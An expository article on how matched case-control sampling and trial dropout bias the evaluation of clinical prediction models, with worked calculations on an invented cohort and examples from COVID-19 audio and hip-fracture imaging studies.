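# Selection bias from matched case-control designs and trial dropout in clinical machine-learning evaluations

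## Prognostic models and the patients they are tested on

A prognostic model estimates the probability that a patient will have a given health event within a given time. Some models are regression equations short enough to work out on paper, while others are neural networks that run inside a hospital's record system. Doctors use these probabilities to decide, for instance, who gets a preventive drug, so they need to know how accurate the model is. A model's measured accuracy can differ considerably from one set of patients to another.

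Selection bias is the error that arises when the patients in the analysis differ from the patients the model is meant for, in ways related to the predictors or the outcome. Two common research practices can cause it. One is matching, in which investigators take patients who had the event and look for similar patients who did not. Investigators also often exclude patients who left the study early. Both practices have good reasons behind them, but they change which patients are used to evaluate the model.

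Scores can differ widely between study designs. *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations* reports a mean score of 0.70 under one design and 0.85 under the other, in the same health system, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Each design had its own models as well as its own patients, so the gap does not isolate the effect of selection.

### What a prediction refers to

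A predicted risk means little unless the model's developers specify which patients it applies to, when it is calculated, which event it predicts and over what period.

The target population is the patients on whom clinicians would use the model, at the time they would use it. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (Delord, 2026) uses the example of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, for which these are patients with chronic kidney disease and the outcome is progression to kidney failure. The index date is the date of the prediction, so predictors come from before it and the outcome from after it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model used before surgery to predict death within 28 days. This model can use only information available before the operation, even if events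 during surgery are informative. The time horizon is the length of the outcome period, which is 28 days for this model and ten years for QR4, a cardiovascular tool.

A prognostic model should be tested in the population and setting it is intended for. In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) use the title term for this kind of test, and they complain that many studies use whatever dataset is convenient. UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, is convenient, but it recruited people aged 40 to 69, and Riley and colleagues point out that testing a model on it does not show how well the model performs in younger or older people.

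*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for appraising studies of prediction models, defines risk of bias as the potential for systematic error in the estimates of a model's performance for the target population. This error can make a model look better or worse than it is. Assessors who use the checklist have to judge whether the inclusions and exclusions left a representative dataset.

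### An invented cohort

The effects of selection are easiest to follow when the truth is known, so the calculations below all use the same invented target population of 10,000 patients, 8,000 younger and 2,000 older. Each patient is positive or negative at the index date for a marker, such as a protein in stored blood. The horizon is five years, everyone is followed to the end, and nobody dies of anything else.

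| Group | Patients | Events | No event | True five-year risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Older, marker positive | 1,120 | 320 | 800 | 28.6% |
| Older, marker negative | 880 | 80 | 800 | 9.1% |
| Younger, marker positive | 1,660 | 100 | 1,560 | 6.0% |
| Younger, marker negative | 6,340 | 100 | 6,240 | 1.6% |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | 9,400 | 6.0% |

Each risk is events divided by patients, so 320/1,120 gives 28.6%. The best possible model using age and the marker returns these four risks, and we call it the correct model.

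### How to score it

Many decisions need a cut-off. Suppose doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least 10%. The correct model then flags only the 1,120 older patients with a positive marker.

Sensitivity, the share of patients with the event whom the model flags, is 53.3% (320 of 600). Specificity, the share of patients without the event whom it leaves unflagged, is 91.5% (8,600 of 9,400). Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who go on to have the event, is 28.6% (320 of 1,120). Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, stress how different these measures are for a clinician. Sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the outcome, which nobody knows when the model makes its prediction, whereas PPV is conditional on the prediction.

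PPV also depends heavily on how common the event is among the patients tested. Van Calster and colleagues apply ADNEX, a diagnostic model for ovarian tumours, to 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At a 10% cut-off, the model flagged 414 of those 434 women and 164 of the 460 with benign tumours. Its PPV was 414/578, or 72%. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same but only one woman in ten had a malignant tumour, the PPV would be 23%.

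The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a random patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it, with ties counting as half. For a single yes/no predictor, it equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. The marker is positive in 420 of the 600 patients with the event and negative in 7,040 of the 9,400 without it, so its AUC is (0.700 + 0.749)/2 = 0.724. For age, 400 of the 600 patients with the event are older and 7,800 of the 9,400 without it are younger, which gives a slightly higher AUC of (0.667 + 0.830)/2 = 0.748.

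With both predictors there are four levels of risk, and the AUC takes a count of pairs:

| Group of the patient with the event | Events | Patients without the event at lower risk | At equal risk | Pairs ranked correctly, ties as half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Older, marker positive | 320 | 8,600 | 800 | 2,880,000 |
| Older, marker negative | 80 | 7,800 | 800 | 656,000 |
| Younger, marker positive | 100 | 6,240 | 1,560 | 702,000 |
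| Younger, marker negative | 100 | 0 | 6,240 | 312,000 |

The total is 4,550,000 out of 600 × 9,400 = 5,640,000 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.807. The true scores in the target population are 0.748, 0.724 and 0.807.

AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If a programming error doubled every risk the correct model gives, its AUC would still be 0.807, but doctors would be telling patients at 28.6% that their risk was 57%. The model would have poor calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and the event rates that follow. The simplest summary of calibration is the O/E ratio, which is observed events divided by expected events, where the expected number is the sum of the predicted risks. If the faulty model predicts 1,200 events and 600 occur, its O/E ratio is 0.5. A ratio above 1 means that the model underestimates risk. ADNEX ranked the women well, with an AUC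 of 0.91, but had an O/E ratio of 1.23.

A ratio of 1 is weak evidence by itself. A model that gave all 10,000 patients a risk of 6% would have a ratio of 1 and an AUC of 0.5. This is why Riley and colleagues want calibration curves across the whole range of predictions, which show where a model's predictions are too high or too low.

### How researchers choose their patients

In a cohort study, investigators define a group of patients, record the predictors at the index date and follow everyone to see who has the event. The invented population is a cohort if investigators study all of it. The drawback is cost, because if the marker requires an expensive assay, the team must pay for 10,000 assays to learn about 600 events.

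In a case-control study, investigators select patients by outcome. They collect cases, who had the event, and sample controls, who did not. With one control for each of 600 cases, they would need 1,200 assays. The design saves more assays when the event is rarer, and Ten Haaf and Steyerberg (2016) note in *Methods for individualized assessment of absolute risk in case-control studies* that such studies also take less time. However, the investigators set the proportion of cases themselves, so the 50% event rate among these 1,200 patients does not reflect anyone's real risk.

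Investigators can correct for the sampling in a nested case-control study because they draw cases and controls from a fully listed cohort and can calculate each person's chance of selection. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* (Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2008) gives a small example. In a full population, a test is positive in 30 people with the disease and 100 of the 400 without it, so the PPV is 30/130, or 0.23. Investigators keep all the cases and a random 160 of the 400 others, of whom 40 test positive. The raw PPV is now 30/70, or 0.43. Each control had a 40% chance of selection and so represents 2.5 people, which gives a corrected PPV of 30/(30 + 2.5 × 40), or 0.23. The multiplier is an inverse probability weight, which is one divided by a patient's probability of being in the analysed data. In an ordinary case-control study, investigators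 don't know the size of the source population, so they can't calculate this weight.

The same paper tested this on 1,295 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, drawing 100 samples at each of four ratios of controls to cases. The weighted PPV of a blood test had a median of 0.30, the same as in the full group. This is good evidence that the weighting works when controls are sampled at random from a complete cohort. But the controls were not matched, and the test result and disease were measured at practically the same time, so there was no long follow-up during which patients could drop out.

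For outcomes that develop over years, investigators usually select controls at the time each case occurs. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* (Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The investigators list every cohort member with follow-up time and outcome. For each case, they identify the members who were still under observation and free of the event on the day the case had it (the risk set), and draw one or more controls from them at random. One person can serve as a control for several cases, or become a case later, so the team should keep a single record per person when testing a model. Even without matching, these controls are not quite a random sample of the patients who never had the event, because people who stayed under observation longer had more chances of being selected. The invented cohort avoids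 this complication by drawing its controls from the patients who were free of the event at five years.

In a matched design, the investigators choose controls who resemble the cases on stated factors such as age, sex or medical history. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for authors, distinguishes individual matching, where each case gets its own control or controls, from frequency matching, where only the overall distributions of those factors have to agree. In the invented cohort, matching one to one on age would give 400 older and 200 younger controls, so two thirds of the controls would be older, compared with 17% of all patients without the event.

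Researchers accept this to control for confounding, the mixing of one factor's effect with another's. Suppose they want to know whether the protein behind the marker causes the event. Older patients have a positive marker more often (56% against 21%) and also have more events, so age accounts for some of the link between marker and event. A random draw of controls may include too few older patients to compare cases and controls at each age, and *Unconditional or Conditional Logistic Regression Model for Age-Matched Case–Control Data?* gives this as a main reason for matching. But *Thrombosis after Travel*, a commentary on a study that used patients' partners as controls, explains that matching on anything related to the exposure distorts the sample of controls and pulls the estimated effect towards zero. Couples tend to travel together, so the partners had travelled more than the population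 they represented, and the investigators had to correct for this in the analysis.

This reasoning applies to the search for causes. Bashir, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Cohort and Case–Control Studies*, warn that a design suited to finding causes may not suit prediction. They give the example of a smoker's yellow fingertips, which may help to predict gum disease without causing it. Someone building a prognostic model wants to use age, the best single predictor in the table above, but matching on age removes it from the comparison between cases and controls. An AUC that compares each case only with controls who share its matching factors is called the covariate-adjusted AUC, and it measures something different from the ordinary AUC.

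### Stopping treatment, leaving and dying

Patients also leave an analysis after it has begun. Study reports tend to group three events together as "discontinued", but these events have quite different consequences for a score.

Suppose a team wants to use data from a trial of a tablet to test a model that predicts five-year risk of stroke. One patient stops taking the tablet in the second year because of nausea but keeps coming to the clinic, so the team will still know at five years whether this patient had a stroke. People may disagree about whether the model should predict risk for patients who take the tablet or for all patients prescribed it, but the outcome is not missing, so excluding this patient is the analyst's choice.

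An early leaver is a patient whose observation ended before the outcome period was over, for some reason other than death or the event itself. For example, a patient might move abroad in the second year and lose contact with the team. Statisticians call such a record censored. Riley and colleagues note that calibration at five years is difficult to check for these patients because their true outcomes are unknown. Patients whom the team observed for the whole period are completers, and analyzing only completers can mislead if the leavers were sicker or healthier than the rest.

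A third patient dies of cancer in the second year, without having had a stroke. Observation ends early here too, but we know that this patient did not have a stroke within five years. Bashir and colleagues define a competing risk as an event that prevents the outcome or fundamentally alters the probability of observing it, and death is the clearest example. An analyst who treats the death like an early departure from the study assumes the patient might still have a stroke, and will tend to overstate how many strokes a clinic will see. If the outcome is death from any cause, the death counts as the event.

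### Selection, stated formally

Write X for the predictors, Y for the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none) and S for inclusion, so that S = 1 marks a patient in the analysed data. The target population has some joint distribution of predictors and outcome, P(X, Y). The study team sees only P(X, Y | S = 1), the distribution among the patients included. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(X, Y | S = 1) = P(X, Y) × P(S = 1 | X, Y) / P(S = 1)

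Selection bias depends on P(S = 1 | X, Y), the probability that a patient with predictors X and outcome Y is included in the data. If this probability is the same for every patient, as when a team analyses a random half of its records, each score is still right on average but less precise.

Inclusion can also depend on the predictors alone. Suppose a hospital clinic sees all 2,000 older patients of the invented cohort and a random quarter of the younger ones. The risk in each of the four groups is unchanged, and the correct model still has an O/E ratio of 1. Delord states the general result that selection on a model's own predictors, however strong, changes who is in the data but not their risk given those predictors. The other scores do change. The AUC is 0.788 in the clinic and 0.807 in the target population, and at the 10% cut-off sensitivity rises from 53% to 71% while specificity falls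 from 91.5% to 77.5%. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, frame the problem as the gap between a model's expected loss in the target population and in the selected sample, where loss is a penalty for prediction error. If the penalty is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the average loss is the Brier score, which for the correct model is 0.087 in the clinic and 0.049 in the target population.

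A case-control study with random controls, by contrast, selects patients on the outcome alone. The predictors keep their distribution within cases and within controls, so sensitivity, specificity and AUC are unaffected. With 600 cases and 600 random controls, the AUC is still 0.807 on average. But calibration and PPV are badly distorted. In the sample, 86% of the older marker-positive patients had the event, and the correct model has an O/E ratio of about 4.4, so it appears to grossly underestimate risk.

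Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, explains that discrimination, which AUC measures, depends on the distribution of predictors given the outcome, while calibration depends on the distribution of the outcome given the predictors. He expects prognostic models, which mostly predict effects from causes, to keep their calibration but change their AUC when they move between clinics. Calibration is sure to hold only if the model was perfectly calibrated to begin with. A model that errs for older patients will appear less well calibrated in clinics that have more of them. In published validations of cardiovascular models, he found that AUC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, but only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, so this evidence is weak.

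Problems arise on both counts when inclusion depends on predictors and outcome together, or on something outside the model that is related to the outcome. For example, the four-variable Kidney Failure Risk Equation needs a urine test that doctors often order because they are already worried about a patient, so patients with a result on file may be at higher risk than others of the same age, sex and kidney function. Suppose that half of the 1,120 older marker-positive patients look frail, and that 224 of the 320 events occur in that half. A study that enrols only the frail patients finds a risk of 40%, compared with 28.6% in the target population, so the correct model has an O/E ratio of 1.4 in this group. Such distortions can cancel out, but Delord treats that as a special case, and nobody should count on it.

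Weighting corrects the distortion if the analyst knows P(S = 1 | X, Y) and if this probability is above zero for every kind of patient in the target population. The second condition is needed because weighting cannot account for patients the study could never have included.

Matched sampling makes a patient's inclusion depend jointly on predictors and outcome. The age-matched sample of 600 cases and 600 controls includes every case, but an older patient without the event has a 25% chance of inclusion (400/1,600) and a younger one a 2.6% chance (200/7,800). These probabilities are known because the investigators set them. Patients who drop out of a trial often leave for health reasons that the study never recorded, and an analyst can only estimate their probability of staying.

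## What a score from matched patients measures

The age-matched sample from the invented cohort consists of all 600 patients who had the event, 400 older controls and 200 younger ones. Half of the older patients without the event have a positive marker, as do a fifth of the younger ones, so on average the matched sample contains these patients:

| Group | Cases | Matched controls | Cases as a share of the group | True five-year risk |
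|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Older, marker positive | 320 | 200 | 61.5% | 28.6% |
| Older, marker negative | 80 | 200 | 28.6% | 9.1% |
| Younger, marker positive | 100 | 40 | 71.4% | 6.0% |
| Younger, marker negative | 100 | 160 | 38.5% | 1.6% |

Matching has changed how the groups rank as well as the percentages. In the matched data, the proportion of cases is highest among younger marker-positive patients, although their true risk is about a fifth of that of older marker-positive patients.

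### What happens to the scores

Two thirds of both the cases and the controls are now older, so age does not distinguish them, and its AUC is (0.667 + 0.333)/2 = 0.500. The marker is positive in 420 of the 600 cases and 240 of the 600 controls, so its AUC is (0.700 + 0.600)/2 = 0.650. The correct model, which uses both age and the marker, ranks the case above the control in 210,000 of the 600 × 600 = 360,000 pairs, counting ties as half, for an AUC of 0.583.

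A team using this sample would prefer the marker alone (0.650) to the correct model (0.583). The correct model is clearly better in the target population, but it does badly here because it relies heavily on age.

Some of the distortion has nothing to do with matching, because any sample with one control per case has an event rate of 50%. Adding a column for 600 randomly chosen controls separates the two effects:

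| Score | Target population | Random controls | Age-matched controls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AUC, age | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.500 |
| AUC, marker | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.650 |
| AUC, correct model | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.583 |
| Specificity of the correct model at 10% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 66.7% |
| PPV of a positive marker | 15.1% | 73.6% | 63.6% |
| O/E ratio, correct model | 1.0 | 4.4 | 3.2 |

Random controls distort only the PPV and the O/E ratio, while matched controls distort every measure in the table except sensitivity, which stays at 53.3% because the sample includes every case.

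A patient with a positive marker has a 15.1% chance of the event (420 of 2,780), but the marker's positive predictive value in the matched sample is 63.6% (420 of 660). A doctor who quoted 63.6% to a patient would overstate the risk about fourfold. The increase comes from the sample's artificial event rate. Matching slightly reduces the increase, because it selects more marker-positive controls than a random draw would.

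The same problem affects average precision, which machine-learning papers often report alongside the AUC. To calculate it, an analyst takes each case in turn, finds the PPV among all patients with a predicted risk at least as high, and averages the results. *Is the new model better?* (2020) explains that average precision, unlike the AUC, requires the event rate. For the correct model, average precision is 0.21 in the target population and 0.57 in the matched sample. Matching lowers this model's AUC by more than 0.2, but the design as a whole more than doubles its average precision, so the model could look poor or excellent depending on which score a paper reports.

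Statisticians still treat measuring predictive performance in matched patients as an open practical problem. In *Risk-matched case-control sampling and semiparametric weight calibration for efficient biomarker assessment*, Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026) observe that most work on matched designs has dealt with the association between a marker and a disease. They say that conventional matching makes predictive performance hard to evaluate because it can alter the distributions of both outcomes and predicted risks.

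### Why the AUC falls

The AUC counts correctly ranked pairs, so it depends on which kinds of pair the data contain. The correct model ranks every older patient above every younger one, so it gets a pair right when only the case is older and wrong when only the control is older. When both patients are in the same age group, only the marker can separate them, and the model scores 0.65 on average.

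| Kind of pair | Share of pairs in the cohort | Share in the matched sample | Correct model's score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Older case, younger control | 55.3% | 22.2% | 1 |
| Same age group | 39.0% | 55.6% | 0.65 |
| Younger case, older control | 5.7% | 22.2% | 0 |

Multiplying the shares by the scores gives 0.807 for the cohort and 0.583 for the matched sample. The model makes the same prediction for a given patient in both. Matching removes most of the pairs that age makes easy and adds pairs in which age is misleading, until the two kinds are equally common and their effects cancel out.

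The marker also scores lower against matched controls, because some of its ability to find cases comes from its link with age. *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease*, a review, explains that matching makes controls more similar to cases on everything that correlates with the matching factor, so a valid marker looks weaker than it is. In the invented cohort, 40% of matched controls have a positive marker, compared with 25% of ordinary controls.

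### Added value looks larger than it is

Researchers who discover a marker usually want to know how much it adds to what doctors already use. In the invented cohort, adding the marker to age raises the AUC from 0.748 to 0.807, a true gain of 0.059.

Now suppose a team has only the matched sample. Age scores 0.500 there. The best possible combination of age and marker ranks the four groups by their share of cases in the sample, so younger marker-positive patients come first and older marker-negative patients last. It has an AUC of 0.670. The apparent gain is 0.170, almost three times the true one, and nearly all of the excess comes from having reduced the baseline to a coin toss. (The ranking is also wrong for real patients, which matters when a team trains a model on matched data.)

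In *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2012) measured how large this distortion can become. They simulated a risk factor and a biomarker from bivariate normal models, which allow the two to be correlated, and also used data from a study that aimed to identify critically ill patients. In both settings they compared the true ROC curves with those from matched and unmatched case-control samples. Matching made the biomarker alone look worse than it was, but made the improvement from adding it to the risk factors look 2 to 10 times too large. The bias was worst for biomarkers that correlated strongly with the matching factors.

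A simple bivariate normal model shows where such multiples come from. Let the risk factor and the marker each have a standard deviation of 1. Cases have a mean risk factor *a* units higher than ordinary controls and a mean marker *b* units higher, and the correlation between the two variables is ρ in both groups. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the marker alone has a true AUC of

Φ(b/√2).

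Controls matched on the risk factor also have a risk factor *a* units above that of ordinary controls. Because the marker follows the risk factor, it is ρa units higher in them too, and the gap between cases and controls shrinks to b − ρa. The marker's AUC in the matched sample is therefore

Φ((b − ρa)/√2).

The best combination of both variables has a true AUC of Φ(Δ/√2), where Δ² = (a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²). In the matched sample it has an AUC of Φ((b − ρa)/√(2(1 − ρ²))), as long as b is larger than ρa. With a = b = 1, the risk factor and the marker each have a true AUC of 0.760, and the results are:

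| Correlation | Marker alone, matched | True gain from adding the marker | Gain in the matched sample | Overstatement |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.760 | 0.081 | 0.260 | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.033 | 0.158 | 4.9 times |
| 0.8 | 0.556 | 0.012 | 0.093 | 7.9 times |

As the correlation rises, the marker adds less to the risk factor, so the true gain shrinks towards zero. The apparent gain shrinks more slowly, because the matched study measures it from a baseline of 0.5. Even when the correlation is zero, the matched study overstates the marker's added value threefold. When the correlation is negative, the marker alone would look better in the matched sample than in the population, so matching does not always produce the underestimate that Fan and colleagues found. An underestimate is still the usual result, because markers of disease tend to rise with its other risk factors.

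Fan and colleagues also found examples in which matching reversed the ranking of two biomarkers. To reproduce this, suppose the laboratory measures a second protein that follows age more closely than the marker does. Among older patients, it is positive in 380 of the 400 with the event and 1,360 of the 1,600 without it. Among younger patients, it is positive in 40 of the 200 with the event and 624 of the 7,800 without it. Its AUC in the target population is 0.744, slightly above the marker's 0.724. In the age-matched sample, its AUC is 0.553, below the marker's 0.650.

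This reversal is misleading if doctors will use one protein alone, because the second protein is then the better choice and the matched study favors the marker. But doctors can almost always combine the protein with age, and then the marker is better, with an AUC of 0.807 compared with 0.770 for the second protein. In this example, the matched study identifies the right protein to add to age but gives the wrong size for the gain. A hospital needs the correct size to decide whether the test is worth buying.

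In an editorial on these findings, *Caution Is Needed in the Interpretation of Added Value of Biomarkers*, Pencina (2012) suggests that the bias may help explain why so many cardiovascular biomarkers fail to live up to early results. Early studies are often matched to save money, and a marker that looks promising in one of them then adds little when researchers validate it in a cohort. This explanation is plausible, but we can't tell from the simulations how many of the failures it accounts for, because chance and overfitting also inflate early results.

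In an interview about the editorial, Pencina gives another example of how much age matters. Two papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* studied similar biomarkers, but only one concluded that they improved risk prediction. Pencina thinks the fundamental difference was the age range of the cohorts, which was forty years in one and four in the other. Age predicts little among people of nearly the same age, so a marker has more room to improve the prediction. Matching on age artificially creates much the same situation. Pencina advises matching on as few variables as possible, and not on age or other important predictors.

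A nested case-control study with random controls avoids this problem. *Pivotal evaluation of the accuracy of a biomarker used for classification* recommends this design, with specimens collected before anyone knows the outcomes and tested blind. Researchers may still match to gain precision. In simulations reported in *Estimating improvement in prediction with matched case control designs* (Bansal and Pepe, 2013), matching made estimates of most measures of improvement more precise but some less precise, and the benefit was smaller with more controls per case. A team gets that benefit only if it has data on the matching factors for the whole cohort, which it needs to restore the population scores.

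### Comparing patients of the same age

A matched sample can directly estimate the covariate-adjusted AUC, which compares each case only with controls who share its matching factors. Among older patients in the invented cohort, the marker is positive in 80% of cases and 50% of controls, so its AUC is (0.80 + 0.50)/2 = 0.650. Among younger patients, it is positive in 50% of cases and 20% of controls, so its AUC is (0.50 + 0.80)/2 = 0.650. The covariate-adjusted AUC is the average over all 600 cases, which is also 0.650.

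Matching does not change the covariate-adjusted AUC, which is 0.650 in both the full cohort and the matched sample. The investigators drew controls at random within each age group, so half of the older controls and a fifth of the younger ones have a positive marker in the matched sample, as in the full cohort.

Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, give a method that also works for markers with many values. The analyst first describes how the marker is distributed among controls at each value of the covariate. Each case then gets a percentile, which is the proportion of controls like them with a lower marker value, plus half of those with an equal value. The average of these percentiles is the covariate-adjusted AUC. In the invented cohort, an older case with a positive marker is above the half of older controls who are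 negative and level with the rest, so the percentile is 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75. The other percentiles are 0.25 for older marker-negative cases, 0.90 for younger marker-positive cases and 0.40 for younger marker-negative cases. The average is

(320 × 0.75 + 80 × 0.25 + 100 × 0.90 + 100 × 0.40)/600 = 0.650.

A team still has to make this adjustment explicitly after matching. Janes and Pepe (2008), in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, found that adjusting for the matching factors is essential because unadjusted summaries can be biased. Pooling the 600 cases and 600 controls compares each case with all the controls, including those of the other age group. For the correct model, this gives an AUC of 0.583. The covariate-adjusted AUC is 0.650, because within an age group the model ranks patients exactly as the marker does.

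The marker scores 0.650 either way only because it has two values and the groups have identical age distributions. In the bivariate normal example with a correlation of 0.5, the marker scores 0.638 with pooling and 0.658 with adjustment. Janes and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a marker that has higher values at one study centre than at another. When both centres have the same proportion of cases, pooling makes the marker look worse than it is at either centre. When cases make up 36% of patients at one centre and 83% at the other, pooling makes it look better. In *Estimating the receiver operating characteristic curve in studies that match controls*, Fan, Pepe and Seymour (2013) add that researchers who evaluate imaging tests often don't realise that a matched study needs an adjusted curve, and they offer a computationally simpler way to calculate one.

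The covariate-adjusted AUC measures how well a score separates patients who will have the event from patients of the same age who won't. This is useful to a scientist who wants to know whether a protein provides information that age does not. It's also close to what a clinic would see if all its patients were of similar age.

A score from matched patients doesn't show how well a model will rank patients in an ordinary clinic, who differ in age. It can't show that the correct model is better than the marker, since both score 0.650. It also doesn't give the marker's added value. The true gain over age alone is 0.059, but subtracting age's score within an age group, 0.500, from 0.650 gives 0.150. Janes and Pepe warn that matching greatly complicates any estimate of what a marker adds to the matching factors.

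An average can also hide differences between groups. The marker works equally well in both age groups of the invented cohort, but a marker with an AUC of 0.80 in younger patients and 0.575 in older ones would have the same covariate-adjusted AUC, because two thirds of the cases are older. Reporting the groups separately makes sense if each has enough cases.

Janes and colleagues have a more basic objection to their own measure, which is that clinicians do not have to pick out the case from a pair of patients. They prefer to fix an acceptable false-positive rate, apply it at every value of the covariate and report the sensitivity. In their example, a study of hearing tests on 5,056 infant ears, one test had an AUC of 0.63 and another 0.60 after adjustment for age and sex. With the false-positive rate set at 20% for each age and sex, the tests detected 35% and 33% of the impaired ears. These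 percentages are much more useful to a screening programme than the AUCs, and they show that neither test is very good on its own.

### Matching a test set on purpose

In the designs discussed so far, matching was an unwanted drawback of an inexpensive way to collect data, but some teams match their test data deliberately to find out what a model relies on.

The need arises mostly with models that analyze images or sound. An analyst can see that a regression equation includes age, but a neural network that analyzes X-rays may infer a patient's age from the bones, or the hospital from how the machine renders the image, even though neither was listed as a predictor. If such a factor is associated with the outcome in the data, the network can score well by detecting it. On a test set where the factor has the same distribution in cases and controls, a model that uses only that factor will score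 about 0.5, just as age does in the matched sample. A score reliably above 0.5 must therefore come from something else.

The source of the data is an obvious factor to check. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) simulated a biased model that tended to give higher scores to images from one of two sources. The combined AUC was too high when more of the positive images came from that source, and too low when more of the negative images did. Drawing positives and negatives from that source with the same probability reduced the distortion, but with a strongly biased model the AUC was still not exactly right.

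#### Detecting COVID-19 from a cough

A large British study from the COVID-19 pandemic shows what a matched test can reveal. In this diagnostic study, the model estimates whether a person is infected now, and there is no follow-up. By July 2022, the investigators had found 93 papers on detecting the infection from recordings of coughs, breathing or speech, and 44 of these reported a score above 0.90. The investigators collected recordings from 67,842 people with a laboratory test result, 23,514 of whom tested positive, and published their findings in 2024.

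They first split the participants at random into training and test sets. Their best model, a neural network that classified recordings of people reading a sentence aloud, had an AUC of 0.846. They then built a matched test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, with equal numbers of each for every combination of age band, gender, recruitment route and six symptom variables. The same model's AUC on this set was 0.619. Finally, they assembled a test set to resemble the general population, in which 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. The model's AUC on that set was 0.733.

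Recruitment explains most of the gap. Many volunteers came through the national testing service, which mostly tested people because they had symptoms. Others came from a survey that tested a random sample of the population. In the combined dataset, infection and symptoms were far more closely correlated than in ordinary life. The investigators put the correlation at 0.66 among participants, compared with 0.15 in an illustrative population where 2% of people are infected. A model that could detect illness from the audio would therefore do very well on the random split, even if it detected nothing specific to COVID-19.

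The pair count used for age also works for symptoms. In the simulated general population, the infected person has symptoms and the uninfected person does not in 52% of pairs (0.65 × 0.80). The reverse is true in only 7% of pairs, and in the remaining 41% both people have symptoms or neither does. A model that detects symptoms scores higher because of this imbalance. In the matched set, the first two kinds of pair are equally common, so the model has no such advantage.

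All three scores are correct, but they apply to different groups of people. The score of 0.846 applies to people recruited through the same mixture of routes as the volunteers. No screening programme would recruit that way, so this score is mainly useful for comparing models within the study. The score of 0.733 is the closest estimate of performance in a public screening programme, provided the assumed symptom rates are right. The score of 0.619 measures how much information the recordings add beyond age, gender, recruitment route and reported symptoms. It would be wrong to quote it as the model's accuracy in the population, because infected people there have more symptoms than uninfected people.

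Someone deciding whether to use the audio model also needs to compare it with asking people about their symptoms. In the simulated general population, a single yes/no question about symptoms would have an AUC of (0.65 + 0.80)/2 = 0.725, almost as high as the audio model's. A model that used a fuller symptom questionnaire and demographic details scored 0.757. Adding the audio raised this to 0.787, so the recordings did add some information, though on their own they were no better than asking about symptoms.

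The remaining AUC of 0.619 may not come entirely from the infection either. Matching accounts only for factors that investigators have measured, and people could still differ in others, such as the rooms where they made their recordings. The team's exploratory analyses suggested that unmeasured factors explained some of the remaining accuracy, but the results were inconclusive. The team has better evidence that the figure does not depend on one unusual group. It calculated the AUC separately in the 88 largest combinations of matching factors, and the confidence interval included 0.62 in 84 of them. These comparisons also address the worry about pooling, because each was between people who shared all the matching factors.

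An earlier study, *Sounds of COVID-19* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2022), collected recordings through a smartphone app and balanced the demographics of the training participants, but not their symptoms. Its model had an AUC of 0.71 on 200 test participants. When the researchers deliberately introduced flaws, such as putting recordings of the same person in both training and test data, the AUC rose to as high as 0.90. But 84% of infected participants had symptoms, compared with 49% of uninfected participants. Among recordings from uninfected people, the model correctly classified 85% as negative when the person had no symptoms, but only 56% when the person had symptoms. This suggests that the model partly detected illness in general, even though the researchers had balanced age and gender.

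#### Hip fractures and hospital scanners

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, matched on progressively more factors. They trained a neural network on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system, of which 3% showed a fracture, and tested it on 5,970 others. They then formed four smaller test sets by keeping all 207 X-rays with a fracture and choosing a similar number without one in different ways:

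| How the team chose X-rays without a fracture | X-rays in the test set | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|
| All of them | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| At random | 416 | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent fall | 416 | 0.67 |
| Matched on these and on hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 |

The hospital variables included the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Once the team had matched on all of them, the network did no better than guessing (95% confidence interval for the AUC 0.46 to 0.58). In the random sample, which served as a control, reducing the test set and raising the fracture rate to 50% hardly changed the AUC, so the later falls must come from the matching. As in the invented cohort, the precision-recall curve, which average precision summarises, looked much better in the 50% samples than at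 the original fracture rate.

A matched test finds a problem only if the investigators recorded and matched on the right factor. If Badgeley and colleagues had matched only on age and sex, they would have concluded that the network was detecting fractures. They could identify the scanner model from the X-ray with an AUC that rounded to 1.00, and could predict fracture from hospital variables, without any image, with an AUC of 0.89. A team can run both tests before it builds a matched set, and the results suggest which factors to match on.

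It's also possible to match on too much. A patient who can't stand after a fall may have a fracture, and is likely to get a priority order because they can't stand. Matching on priority then removes some of the difference between patients with and without fractures that a good model should detect. The score of 0.52 shows that this network had learned little that the hospital's records did not already contain. It doesn't prove that the network couldn't detect fractures at all, and with only 207 fractures, a small remaining ability would be hard to measure.

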